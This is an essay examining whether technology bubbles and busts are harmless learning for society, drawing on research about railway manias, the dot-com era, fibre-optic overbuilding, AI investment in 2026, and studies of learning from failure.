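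In London, a company set up to sell Brush's system started several "little Brushes", each with the exclusive right to supply lighting in a territory. Small investors could trade more cheaply on the London Stock Exchange than in New York, and they had two weeks to pay, so they could buy shares they could not afford and sell them before payment was due. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies with a combined authorised capital of £9 million were registered. In May, the main Brush company's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days.

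After the crash in electric lighting, gas companies encouraged Parliament to pass a restrictive law, and London had little electric light until well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it. If bubbles reliably paid for infrastructure, we might expect London to have ended up with more lights, not fewer. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that the episode deprived British entrepreneurs of the chance to gain experience with the technology. They say this loss is hard to measure, but it is the opposite of what the harmless-learning argument would predict. They also warn against drawing conclusions from one example. Even without the bubble, the gas companies might have found another way to hold back electric lighting.

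The University of Maryland says that the four factors help to separate wild speculation from reasonable risk-taking in all 30 later cases. Goldfarb and Kirsch are more modest in *Bubbles and Crashes*. They say that the factors are neither necessary nor sufficient, and in one chapter they discuss technologies for which their theory predicted a bubble that never came.

The theory is also partly circular. Novice investors and a persuasive story are two of its four causes of bubbles, but Goldfarb and Kirsch also use them to help decide whether an episode was a bubble. Bubbles defined this way are therefore likely to involve both. A fairer test is whether these two factors predict large rises and falls in prices, which researchers can measure without knowing who was buying.

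### Major innovations are already successes

All three studies avoid the worst problem with the usual examples, which is that people choose them because they know how they turned out. But two of the studies start from lists of major innovations, and people generally call an innovation major after it has mattered. Goldfarb and Kirsch took their list from scholars who were looking for inventions important enough to affect whole economies. Cold fusion and nuclear-powered aircraft would have had little chance of making such a list, however much money and excitement they attracted.

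*Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the Sorescu team's study, was even more selective. It used only 16 innovations, all of which the team considered epochal, and each had to have reached the market through private companies in the United States or Britain. The later sample of 51 is less exclusive, but it still excludes inventions that failed before anyone could sell them. In the previous section's formula for bias, a technology's value and its chance of entering the list therefore remain positively related.

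Gildea's list of 800 is long enough that it may also include technologies that disappointed everyone. That depends on how he chose them, which his summary with Warren does not explain. If he took them from histories of technology, the list would be skewed toward successes, because historians prefer to write about those.

Studying only successful technologies can reveal what looks like a bubble even when investors made no mistakes. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi built a model in which investors learn how productive a new technology is before deciding whether to adopt it on a large scale. At first the technology is a small part of the economy, so investors can protect themselves against its failure by owning other assets. As large-scale adoption becomes likely, the rest of the economy starts to depend on the technology, and owning other assets no longer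 helps much. Investors then want a higher return for the added risk, so they pay less for the same expected profits.

Suppose a company is expected to earn $10 a share every year indefinitely. Investors who want a 5% return will pay $200 for a share. If they later want 8%, they will pay only $125, which is 37.5% less, even though the company is earning exactly what everyone expected.

Investors in this model cannot profit from the pattern, because they do not know in advance which technologies people will adopt. But a researcher who starts from a list of major innovations has picked the adopted ones, and will repeatedly see prices rise and then fall. Some of the bubbles in the 73% may be this pattern. If so, the figure overstates how often investors in major technologies were fooled, and it is an even weaker guide to technologies that people tried and abandoned.

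The requirement for share prices also removes some successes. Large companies with many products developed some important technologies, and private owners developed others, so share prices do not clearly show how these technologies fared. Even where shares existed, they could be hard to get. In 1879 the telephone company had 338 investors, and the smaller ones held on average more than $1,100 of its shares at face value, about three times what an American worker earned in a year. The requirement mostly excludes technologies that arrived without a boom, so a defender of bubbles who looks only at stock market history will miss many cases in which people got the benefits without a bubble first.

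### Falling prices and useful technologies

None of these studies can show whether a boom was good for society, because a share price is an estimate of what one company's owners will get. RCA's shares lost about 97% of their value between 1929 and 1932, though the usefulness of radio did not fall by anything like that much. An investor who bought at the 1929 peak because they expected broadcasting to become enormous was right, but had to wait until the 1960s to break even, with dividends included. By then RCA was making most of its money from television.

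Insulin, by contrast, had dramatic effects, particularly on children's health, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it. Ranking technologies by how far their share prices rose or fell would put insulin near the bottom.

Share prices are an especially poor guide to an innovation's value during a bubble. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche examined more than a million patents and found that an innovation in a bubble raises its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justify. Competitors' share prices hardly move, although the innovation hurts their profits. Adding up share prices therefore overstates what the innovation is worth to shareholders as a group. Haddad and his colleagues explain this with a theory in which investors disagree about which companies will win.

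A fall in prices after such a bubble partly corrects a mistake. The shareholders who paid too much have lost money, but some of it went to whoever sold them the shares. INFORMS presents bubbles as good news for innovative companies because these companies may be able to raise money on better terms while prices are high. Those terms are worse for the people buying the shares. Whether society gains depends on what the companies do with the money, and on benefits to customers and other firms that share prices don't include.

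### Dot-com companies that nobody remembers

For the dot-com boom, we can look at individual companies rather than whole technologies. The usual examples are a few huge successes, such as Amazon, and a few famous failures, such as the online toy shop eToys. In February 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although eToys sold only about as much in all of 1999 as Toys "R" Us did in a single day. eToys closed in March 2001. But Goldfarb, Kirsch and their student Michael Pfarrer estimate that people founded about fifty thousand dot-coms between 1998 and 2002, hardly any of which became famous.

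Goldfarb, Kirsch and David Miller studied such companies in *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?* (2007). They worked from business plans that start-ups had sent to investors, so their sample included companies that investors had turned down. This is a much better starting point than a list of companies that sold shares to the public, since most start-ups never get that far. They found that dot-coms survived at least as often as companies in other young industries had. Nearly half were still in business in 2004, well after the crash. Companies that received venture capital were no more likely to survive than those that did not.

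Goldfarb and his co-authors attribute this to a belief, shared by most people in the industry, that an internet company had to "get big fast" or lose its market to a competitor that did. Venture capitalists who believed this put very large sums into a few companies that were trying to dominate whole markets, and many of those companies failed. Smaller companies that served a niche needed less money and often did fine. Goldfarb and his co-authors think the boom may have produced too few new companies, because the belief discouraged people from starting modest ones.

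This supports the harmless-learning argument more than the popular memory of the crash does. A bust can destroy most of an industry's share value and still leave a large proportion of its companies in business. In this case, the famous failures made the boom look worse than it was, as Hobart would expect.

Hobart and Huber praise bubbles for paying for many approaches at once, but dot-com investors mostly funded companies that took the same approach. eToys, the grocery service Webvan and the music shop CDNow sold different things but followed the same theory of how to grow. If that theory was wrong, their failures were not independent, and society learned less from them than it would have from the same number of independent failures.

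The sample omits people who started an internet business without writing a plan or looking for investors, and they may have fared better or worse. Survival is also a weak measure of success, because a company with two employees and no profits counts as a survivor, though its investors may have lost nearly everything.

### The Hiding Hand

Outside the stock market, a long dispute about big construction projects has also moved from a few memorable cases to a large sample. The dispute is over whether people do better if they do not know how hard something will be.

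The economist Albert Hirschman proposed this idea in his 1967 book *Development Projects Observed*, after studying eleven projects financed by the World Bank. One was a paper mill built near large bamboo forests in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as some kinds do once every few decades. The managers arranged to collect bamboo from elsewhere in the country and began experimenting with other fast-growing plants. Hirschman thought the planners might never have built the mill if they had known about the flowering.

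He called this the Hiding Hand. People underestimate how difficult a project will be, but they also underestimate how well they will cope with the difficulties. The two mistakes roughly cancel out, so people take on worthwhile projects they would otherwise have refused. Hobart's hope that his readers will start something crazy is based on much the same idea.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016), using data on 2,062 projects, including dams, railways and bridges. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, projects that cost more than planned should usually exceed their planned benefits by even more. They found this pattern in only about a fifth of the projects they could classify. Planners who were too optimistic about costs were usually too optimistic about benefits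 as well. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein concluded that Hirschman had described an uncommon exception to this tendency, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

Lavagnon Ika, who studies development projects, replied in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018) that this critique of Hirschman had refuted a straw man. Hirschman was interested in how people solve unexpected problems, and in side effects and long-run results that a comparison with the original forecast misses. Ika found more support for Hirschman in his own sample of 161 World Bank projects. Philipp Lepenies objected the same year to any statistical test, arguing that Hirschman wanted to widen people's sense of what was possible, not to propose a law. Flyvbjerg answered his critics and still thought that the planning fallacy explains the evidence better.

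Lepenies may be right about Hirschman's temperament, but Hirschman did suggest that he had found something general, so it is reasonable to ask how often it happens, and 2,062 projects are much better evidence of that than eleven. Ika's stronger point is about what to measure. Suppose planners expect a bridge to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, but it costs 140 and brings 220. The bridge counts against Hirschman because costs overran by 40% and benefits by only 10%, yet its benefits still exceed its cost by 80.

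But that bridge does not support Hirschman either, since planners with an accurate forecast would have built it anyway. Ignorance helps only when a project is worth having and a better-informed planner would have rejected it. This can happen if the planner learns about the difficulties but not the solutions, as with the paper mill. Ignorance hurts when a project is not worth having and was approved only because of an optimistic forecast. Comparing the two effects requires knowing what planners would have decided with better information, which records of costs and benefits do not show. These records also omit the projects that planners rejected, some of which would have been Hirschman's best examples.

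The paper mill's managers could also solve their problem after they discovered it, because the country had other bamboo and they had time to organise the supply before the mill would have gone out of business. Hirschman's two mistakes cancel out only if people can still find a solution once they are in trouble.

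## What busts cost, what they left, and who paid

The harmless-learning argument assumes that society could bear the losses from its past busts. To test that, we have to add up a boom's losses and what it left behind, including effects that share prices don't reflect. People would have built some of what it left behind without the boom, so we also have to estimate how much.

Suppose a boom produces railways worth 100 to society, using labour and materials worth 80, and the crash does 10 of damage. Society gains 10 overall. But if calmer investors would have built a slightly smaller network, worth 90, for 60, society would have gained 30. The boom then left society 20 worse off than it could have been, even though the railways are worth more than they cost.

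Money that only changes hands, such as what a buyer overpays for a share, cancels out in this total, but the labour that went into an unnecessary railway is lost. The total does not show who paid. A family that lost its savings gains little when other people's train tickets become cheaper.

### The economic case for manias

Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, makes perhaps the best economic case for booms that end in busts. He starts from the observation that companies do too little research because they keep only part of the benefit of what they invent. Their customers and other companies get the rest. Morck puts the yearly return on research at 10 to 15% for the company that pays for it and well over 40% for society. A company whose investors want 10% will turn down a project that would return 8% to the company, even if it would return 40% to society.

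Governments use patents and subsidies to encourage investment in new technology, but Morck thinks that both often work badly. A mania also encourages it, though crudely, as investors copy one another, pour money into whatever is new, and fund projects that a careful company would refuse. Many of them lose their money in the crash, but the technology remains. Morck calls their losses "laudable sacrifices to enrich the overall economy".

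Morck cites a model by the economist Lansing in which technology bubbles are worth their crashes if research returns more than 2.5 times as much to society as to the company. Morck's figures meet that condition, since a 40% return to society is 2.7 times a 15% return to the company and four times a 10% return. But these are averages for research that companies chose to do, and a mania's extra money goes to projects they would otherwise have turned down, which may also be worse for society. The gap between the two returns also varies by industry. In one set of estimates that Morck cites, it was very large for pharmaceuticals and close to zero for general machinery. Much of the money in a mania also pays for construction rather than research, and a second railway between the same two cities mostly takes passengers from the first.

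Morck also argues that economies compete, that the losers copy the winners, and that the winners have kept stock markets prone to manias. If manias did more harm than good, he reasons, countries that suppressed them should have pulled ahead. He contrasts Britain with France, which held back share speculation after a crash in 1720 and had only 750 miles of telegraph wire by 1852.

This argument also has a survivorship problem. Most of Morck's examples are countries that became rich, such as the Netherlands, Britain, the United States and Japan. To know whether manias helped them, we would also need to count the countries that had manias and stayed poor. Morck rejects natural resources and imperialism as explanations for prosperity because countries that stayed poor had them too, but he doesn't apply the same test to manias. He does mention the new Latin American republics, which foreign investors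 rushed to fund in the 1820s and which soon had a debt crisis. They are an imperfect counterexample because the speculation happened largely in London.

Causation may also run from wealth to manias. Morck cites research finding that bubbles draw money into middle-income countries but rarely into the poorest ones, so a country may need some wealth before it can have a mania. A rich country can also survive crashes that would cripple a poor one. France was slow to build telegraphs but became rich anyway. Germany and Japan gave banks a larger role after their early stock market booms and did not become poor. Manias may have helped some countries grow, but this list of winners is weak evidence that they did.

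Venture capital provides better evidence about where the extra money goes. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared start-ups first funded in hot markets, when investors were funding many companies, with those first funded in quieter times. The hot-market start-ups were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times investors fund everything they would have funded anyway, "plus new, more radical things". He and Nanda also found signs that the extra money caused the shift towards novel projects.

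So booms seem to fund bolder ideas, not just worse ones. But we can't tell whether the average hot-market start-up was a better investment, because the comparison of values leaves out every company that never went public. Only 13% of venture investments since 1987 had led to a public listing, according to *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Rhodes-Kropf, 2015). Suppose that 13% of start-ups from quiet times go public at an average value of $100 million and the rest are worth nothing. The average start-up is then worth $13 million. If only 10% of hot-market start-ups go public, those must be worth $130 million on average to match it.

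### Britain's Railway Mania

In Britain a railway company needed Parliament's permission to build. Parliament approved 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Companies built many of these lines, though not all. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko reports in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) that spending on construction peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Almost all the money came from private individuals.

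An earlier railway mania in the 1830s had also crashed, but its lines went on to earn what Odlyzko calls above-market returns for the people who had funded them. He thinks this experience misled investors in the 1840s into expecting too much from the next boom.

Britain's railway network tripled from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,890 in 1851. In *The Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) compares what promoters of the new lines promised with what investors got. One of his examples is the East Anglian Railway, which was built on unusually cheap, flat land.

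| | Cost per mile, promised | Cost per mile, actual | Yearly revenue per mile, promised | Yearly revenue per mile, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical new line | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 |
| East Anglian | £8,786 | £18,342 | £1,070 | £687 (in 1855) |

Investors expected the typical railway line to bring in yearly revenue of 10% of its construction cost, before running costs. They got between 2.5% and 5%. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares originally priced at £50, which rose to £120 and then fell to £20. She could live on her earnings from *Jane Eyre*, but she wrote that very many people had lost almost their daily bread.

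Society kept the railways, although it had paid for more of them than it needed. By 1914 Britain had about 20,000 miles of line. In *The World's First Railway System*, Casson designed a hypothetical network that provides the same level of service with 13,000 miles. It would have needed better facilities in some places, so it would have saved only about 25% of the construction cost. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, points out that this is still a huge sum. Britain's total investment in railways by 1913 was about 60% of a year's GDP, so the saving would have been about 15% of GDP. He attributes much of the waste to the 1830s and 1840s. In the 1850s Robert Stephenson, the leading railway engineer of the time, eventually estimated the waste in the much smaller network of his day at about 25% as well.

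Casson thinks stronger government planning from 1845 would have avoided most of this waste. Odlyzko doubts it, because the planners would probably have shared the investors' mistakes. Nearly everyone in the 1840s believed that railways would mainly carry people between large cities, but most passengers made short trips. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average journey of 31 miles, and the actual average in early 1843 was 14. Because of this belief, people wanted straight lines that bypassed the towns in between. The prime minister, Robert Peel, praised such lines and compared them to Roman roads. In 1852 the engineer John Hawkshaw told a meeting of railway experts that government planners would have insisted on rigid straight lines, and nobody there contradicted him.

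Casson meant to design the best network possible with the knowledge of the time. But he estimated traffic with a gravity model, which predicts travel between two towns from their sizes and distance apart. British planners in 1845 had no such tool. He also planned for the traffic of 1914. His 13,000-mile network is therefore much better evidence of how much Britain wasted than of what it would have built without a mania.

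Slower construction is a more realistic alternative. Work on a line usually began about a year after approval and took several more years to finish. By the time the lines approved in 1845 had opened and disappointed their owners, Parliament had approved nearly 6,000 miles more. If investors had built fewer lines at a time, they could have seen the low revenues before paying for the rest. Some towns would have waited longer for a railway, and nobody has worked out whether that harm would have outweighed the benefit to investors. Countries could also get railways without a private mania. Odlyzko notes that governments everywhere outside Britain helped heavily with the financing.

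The losses also made people wary of funding more lines. *Railway mania of the 1860s*, another of Odlyzko's studies, describes Britain around 1860 as a country where everybody wanted railways but almost nobody would buy ordinary railway shares. This did not stop construction for long. Britain built about half of the mileage it added between 1860 and 1914 in a few years of the 1860s, during another mania.

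### The fibre-optic bust

Defenders of busts often cite the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks in the United States at roughly $100 billion. European phone companies spent a similar amount in auctions for the right to use radio frequencies for 3G mobile service.

These two sums should be counted separately. The fees for radio frequencies went to European governments, so taxpayers gained what the companies' owners and lenders lost. The auctions created no new frequencies. Laying the cable used up labour and equipment that could have gone into something else, but it left a network behind.

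Ben Thompson writes in Stratechery that this network became the basis of today's internet, and that it "basically existed for free" because the companies that built it had gone bankrupt. The next owners got it cheaply, but it had cost society just as much to build, and bankruptcy only decided who would bear the loss. Bankruptcy may still have done some good, because sending more data through an existing cable costs very little, so an owner who bought it cheaply could charge low prices and attract more users.

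Whether the cable was a good investment for society depends heavily on how long it lay idle, and Thompson gives no figures for how much of it people used or when. Suppose a company spends $100 million on cable that nobody needs for ten years. At 7% interest, $51 million set aside at the start would have grown to $100 million by the time the cable was needed. So laying it early wasted about half the money, even if every strand was eventually useful. The waste would be greater if cable became cheaper in the meantime, and smaller if the spare capacity led people to invent services they would not otherwise have tried, as Thompson believes it did.

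The technology boom and bust also affected people who had never bought a share. Edwards (2026), in *The year the bubble burst*, notes that spending on computers and software added at least three-quarters of a percentage point to American growth in each of the last three years of the 1990s. Unemployment then rose from 3.9% to 6.3% in the three years to mid-2003, or by about one worker in forty, although the bust was not the only cause. Edwards says the recession was shallow partly because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply.

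### What happened to the workers

Even people who kept their jobs could lose out. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, followed skilled French workers who started their careers during the boom. The share of new skilled workers going into information and communication technology rose from about 17% before the boom to 31% at its peak. Those who joined the sector during the boom started on wages 5% higher than similar people who began in other industries, but by 2015 they were earning 6% less. Over their first fifteen years, they earned about €18,000 (4%) less in total.

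The gap does not seem to arise because the boom attracted weaker workers. Hombert and Matray looked at people who joined the industry between 1994 and 1996, when nobody expected a boom, and found that they also ended up 6% behind. Weak demand for technology workers after the crash does not seem to explain the gap either, because those who joined between 2003 and 2005 soon caught up with their peers in other industries.

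Hombert and Matray conclude that the skills people learned in the boom quickly went out of date. Only workers in technical jobs had the long-run wage loss, and those who started at more technical companies lost more. Almost all of the relative decline happened while people stayed in the same job, so layoffs do not explain it. The bust may not explain it either, because they say rapid technical change could have caused both the rush into the industry and the loss of valuable skills.

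The data leave out some people who might have done very well or very badly, because workers disappear from the sample after they move abroad, become unemployed, or start a company and take only dividends. For example, the sample would exclude a French engineer who made a fortune in California or one who never found work again.

Defenders of the harmless-learning argument count experience among the things a bust leaves behind. Some of that experience was clearly useful, and society may have benefited from it more than the workers did. But much of what these workers knew lost its market value within fifteen years, and they bore that loss, not the investors. The boom also drew young people away from other industries, and what they would have achieved there is hard to measure.

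### 1873 and the danger of debt

A boom does much more damage when people pay for it with borrowed money. Edwards, reviewing Liaquat Ahamed's book *1873*, writes that gold discoveries and growing bank deposits funded a boom in railway lending in Europe and America. The lending spread to land in Germany and Austria, and to the rulers of Turkey and Egypt, who borrowed so much that interest took a growing share of tax revenue. In 1873 bond and share prices collapsed, banks failed in waves, and recessions followed in several countries.

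The railways survived, and people still use most of them. Edwards also doubts that the slump was as bad as its reputation suggests. Industrial production held up in Britain, France and Germany. The United States had a long recession, but Ahamed blames this largely on the government's decision to return the dollar to the gold standard. Australia avoided the 1873 crash, kept booming, and had its own crash in the 1890s. Its banks had lent their depositors' money to land speculators, and Edwards says the depression that followed was far deeper than the one in the 1930s.

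Debt makes a bust more damaging because a bank that takes a loss can be forced to cut its lending by much more than it lost. If shareholders lose 5 on a failed railway, they are poorer, but nobody can demand the money from them. Suppose instead that a bank funded the railway. The bank has made loans worth 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 of its owners' money. After the loss, it has loans worth 95 and only 3 of the owners' money. If it has to keep the owners' share at 8% and cannot raise more money, it can support only 37.5 in loans and has to get rid of the other 57.5.

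Many of those loans will have gone to sound businesses that had nothing to do with railways. According to Morck, these businesses then cut investment and lay people off, some of those people can't repay their own loans, and the banks lose still more. Depositors who fear a bank will fail may rush to withdraw their savings, which can make it fail.

Morck cites estimates that financial crises lower a country's GDP by 2 to 10% in the long run. Casson estimated the waste in Britain's railways at 15% of one year's GDP, spread over many decades. Losing even 2% of GDP every year would exceed that within eight years. Morck argues that the crisis estimates overstate the harm if economies would have grown much more slowly without manias. But this argument supports the manias more than the borrowing that funds them, and Morck thinks manias would do more good if less credit went into them. He is not hopeful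 that this will happen, because governments tend to relax their rules as a boom gathers pace.

A fall in share prices can harm the rest of the economy when investors have borrowed to buy shares. According to the website *Railway Mania*, investors in the 1840s could pay for railway shares in instalments, which worked much like borrowing. When the companies asked for the remaining payments, many investors struggled to pay, and promoters abandoned many planned lines. Small investors also borrowed heavily to buy shares in the 1920s but, according to Morck, not in the 1990s. This may be one reason the crash of 2000 did much less damage than the crash of 1929.

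One bust can also help cause the next. Morck thinks the 2008 financial crisis may have grown partly out of the dot-com crash, because central banks responded to the crash by cutting interest rates, and cheap credit then encouraged a housing bubble. Bezos uses 2008 as his example of a bad financial bubble, but if Morck is right, part of its cost should be counted against the industrial bubble that came before it.

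### The AI boom at the end of 2026

Edwards estimates that the world will spend close to a trillion dollars on AI investment in 2026, at least 1% of global GDP. What a bust would leave behind depends on how long the assets last. AI chips last only about five years, which worried Thompson, while Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, says the company's data-centre space and power supply last 15 to 20 years. A $100 million data centre might consist of $60 million of chips and $40 million of buildings and power equipment. If each loses value evenly over its life, after five years the chips are worth nothing and the rest is worth $27–30 million.

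Chips lose value even while idle, so a bust would leave much more behind if people put them to work immediately. They might well, since a bankrupt company's chips would be cheap and many researchers and start-ups would want them. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue already more than covers the yearly cost of the data centres in service, which also suggests that people would keep using many of them. New power supply could be valuable for longer than the chips, and to people with no interest in AI, if the grid can carry it to them. Amazon said in late 2025 that it had added 3.8 gigawatts of capacity in a year and that power might be the industry's main bottleneck.

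The borrowing is more worrying. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is becoming more likely to spread to others. Edwards illustrates the circularity with the chip maker Nvidia, which lends to, or buys stakes in, companies that buy its chips. If those companies failed, Nvidia could lose customers and investments at the same time.

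Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's figures for hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres. They will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, and their total debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. That total includes leases, promised purchases and guarantees as well as borrowing, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). A company may never have to pay out on a guarantee, but if it does, it will probably be during a bust, when it can least afford to.

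In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value before prices partly recovered. The Bank said that recent falls in share prices had limited effects on other markets, and that the British financial system had been resilient. This fits the idea that shareholders can absorb large losses, but it does not show what would happen if AI companies stopped repaying their debts.

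The Bank thinks AI companies' demand for money may be pushing up interest rates around the world, so governments, households and other businesses may already be paying for the boom through more expensive borrowing. Many of them have also benefited, because AI investment has supported global growth. The Bank expects AI companies to need even more money in 2027 and to raise more of it through private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks).

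## When a failure teaches something

Even a very expensive failure can teach almost nothing. An outcome is evidence only if it was more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio, and it determines how far the outcome should change someone's mind:

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(outcome if A is true) / P(outcome if B is true)

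Suppose that in 2000 an investor thought selling pet food online was equally likely to be a good or a bad business. Then Pets.com closed. Young companies often fail even in good businesses, so say the closure had a 90% chance of happening if the business was bad and an 80% chance if it was good. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which should raise the investor's belief that the business was bad from 50% to only about 53%. An investor who decided that nobody could make money selling pet food online would have passed up Chewy, which later succeeded in the same business.

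Suppose an engineer thinks a valve is equally likely to be flawed or sound. A flawed valve bursts in half of all pressure tests, and a sound one in 1% of them. If the valve bursts, the likelihood ratio is 50, and the engineer should be 98% sure that it was flawed. We can learn more from the burst valve than from the failure of Pets.com, even though the valve cost far less, because the size of the loss is not part of the formula.

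We call a failure informative if someone notices it, can trace it to a cause, and should change what they expect of the next attempt. Each of these conditions follows from the likelihood ratio. Suppose a product fails in half of its trials if it is flawed and in 5% if it is sound. When people report every failure, a trial with no reported failure favours the sound product by 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1. When they report only one failure in ten, the ratio falls to 0.995 to 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1, so the lack of a report is almost no evidence that the product is sound. A reported failure is still as informative as before.

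Tracing a failure's cause matters because the failure may be about equally likely under several explanations. Pets.com could have closed because its prices were too low or because too few people were online, and the closure alone does not favour either. Somebody has to look for evidence, such as its accounts, that one explanation predicts and the other does not. The next attempt must also resemble the last one for the lesson to apply. We would expect a bridge to stand for years under light traffic whether or not it could carry heavy lorries.

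Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades assessing critical systems such as flight controls, apply the same test to claims that a system is safe. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they recommend asking whether each piece of evidence would also support the opposite claim.

### Rockets and liver transplants

The best-known evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from orbital rocket launches. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the organisations that carried out these launches between 1957 and 2004. They found that the organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot the lessons of success faster.

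Failed rocket launches meet the conditions for an informative failure unusually well. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out that they are "high profile and hard to conceal". Investigators also work hard to find the cause of such disasters. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Nobody investigates a bankrupt online toy shop this thoroughly, so we should expect people to learn less from most failed companies than from failed rockets.

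The rocket result may also come partly from the statistical method. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested the usual method, which predicts each outcome from an organisation's past successes and past failures. They ran it on 1,000 sets of random data with no learning in them, each containing 1,000 attempts with a 1% chance of failure. The method found a significant effect in more than 99% of the sets.

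This happens because the number of past successes climbs between one failure and the next, while the number of past failures stays the same. Each run ends in a failure, so failures come when the count of successes is at its highest for that run, which makes past successes appear to raise the chance of failure. Because the overall failure rate is not rising, the method can fit the data only by estimating that past failures lower that chance, which looks like learning.

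Bennett and Snyder then looked at 111,719 liver transplants performed in the United States between 1989 and 2011. The usual method again seemed to show hospitals learning from deaths, but the apparent effect was only about half as strong as the one it produces in random data. A simpler comparison showed no sign of learning. When a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same hospital was, if anything, more likely to die that quickly. The risk rose by about 0.7 percentage points from an average of 1.1%, although the estimate is imprecise.

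Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used a similar method, but they do not claim to have refuted it, since its other controls may reduce the problem. The transplant comparison also covers only the next few operations, and a hospital might take a year to change its procedures. The rocket result is plausible because those failures are highly visible and thoroughly investigated, but the statistics alone support it only weakly.

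Researchers who watch organisations at work are usually less optimistic about learning from failure than those who analyse their records. Bennett and Snyder quote Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of the failures in their organisations deserved blame. They typically said 2 to 5%, but said that 70 to 90% were treated as if they did. Employees who expect blame keep quiet about failures, so their colleagues don't learn from them.

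### Other people's failures

Individuals may learn more from other people's failures than from their own. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from 1999 to 2009 as they took up a new kind of bypass surgery, performed on a beating heart instead of a stopped one. The data covered 6,516 operations. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, and adjusted for how ill each patient was.

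| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in the surgeon's later results |
|---|---|
| Own successes | 46% better |
| Own failures | 76% worse |
| Colleagues' failures | 37.5% better |
| Colleagues' successes | No clear change |

KC and his co-authors attribute this to how people assign blame. A surgeon who loses a patient tends to blame bad luck or a hard case, and so sees nothing to correct. When a colleague loses a patient, the same surgeon looks for something the colleague did wrong and tries to avoid it.

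The bias that Bennett and Snyder found pushes results towards learning from failure, so it does not easily explain why surgeons' results got worse after their own failures. But declining skill could produce the same pattern, since deaths would follow deaths whatever the surgeon learned. The evidence on colleagues' failures is also statistically weaker than the evidence on a surgeon's own record. It would also be good to see the study repeated because concerns about Francesca Gino's research led a group of her co-authors to start Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in their joint papers came from.

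A larger study had more mixed results. In *Giving up learning from failures?*, Lee and Park (2024) used data on 307 heart surgeons at 133 Californian hospitals between 2003 and 2018. Surgeons learned from their own failures at first, but stopped once the failures had accumulated. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Lee works, the explanation involves surgeons' motivation and perceived ability to learn, as well as their opportunity to do so. In another study of heart surgery, *The effect of failure on performance over time*, Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020) found that recent failures made later results worse, though less so in teams whose members knew each other well.

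It is hard to tell from hospital records what a failure could have taught a surgeon and what the surgeon actually learned. *Not Learning From Failure—the Greatest Failure of All* (2019), by Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach, separates the two in five experiments with 1,674 people. Participants answered questions that had only two possible answers and then heard whether they were right, so "wrong" revealed the correct answer just as surely as "right" did. But people told they were wrong remembered less on a later test, even when they could earn money by learning. Participants learned as much from watching someone else fail as from watching someone else succeed. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their pride.

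A short quiz is very different from losing a company, and a founder who has lost everything may think about it for years. If these findings do carry over to founders, though, much of the value of a bust lies in what it teaches onlookers. This fits the harmless-learning argument, which is about society as a whole. But onlookers can learn only from failures they hear about, and founders, like surgeons, have reasons to blame luck when they describe their failures.

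### Giving up too soon

People can also learn too much from a failure. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Someone who stops trying a thing after a bad result learns nothing more about it, so a mistaken bad impression lasts.

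Suppose a new method gains 3 half the time and loses 1 half the time, for an average gain of 1, while the old method gains nothing. A hundred companies try the new method once, and each reacts sensibly to what it sees. Fifty gain 3 and become too optimistic, but they keep using the method, and further results bring most of their estimates down towards 1. The other fifty lose 1 and return to the old method, so they get no further results to correct their belief that the new one loses money.

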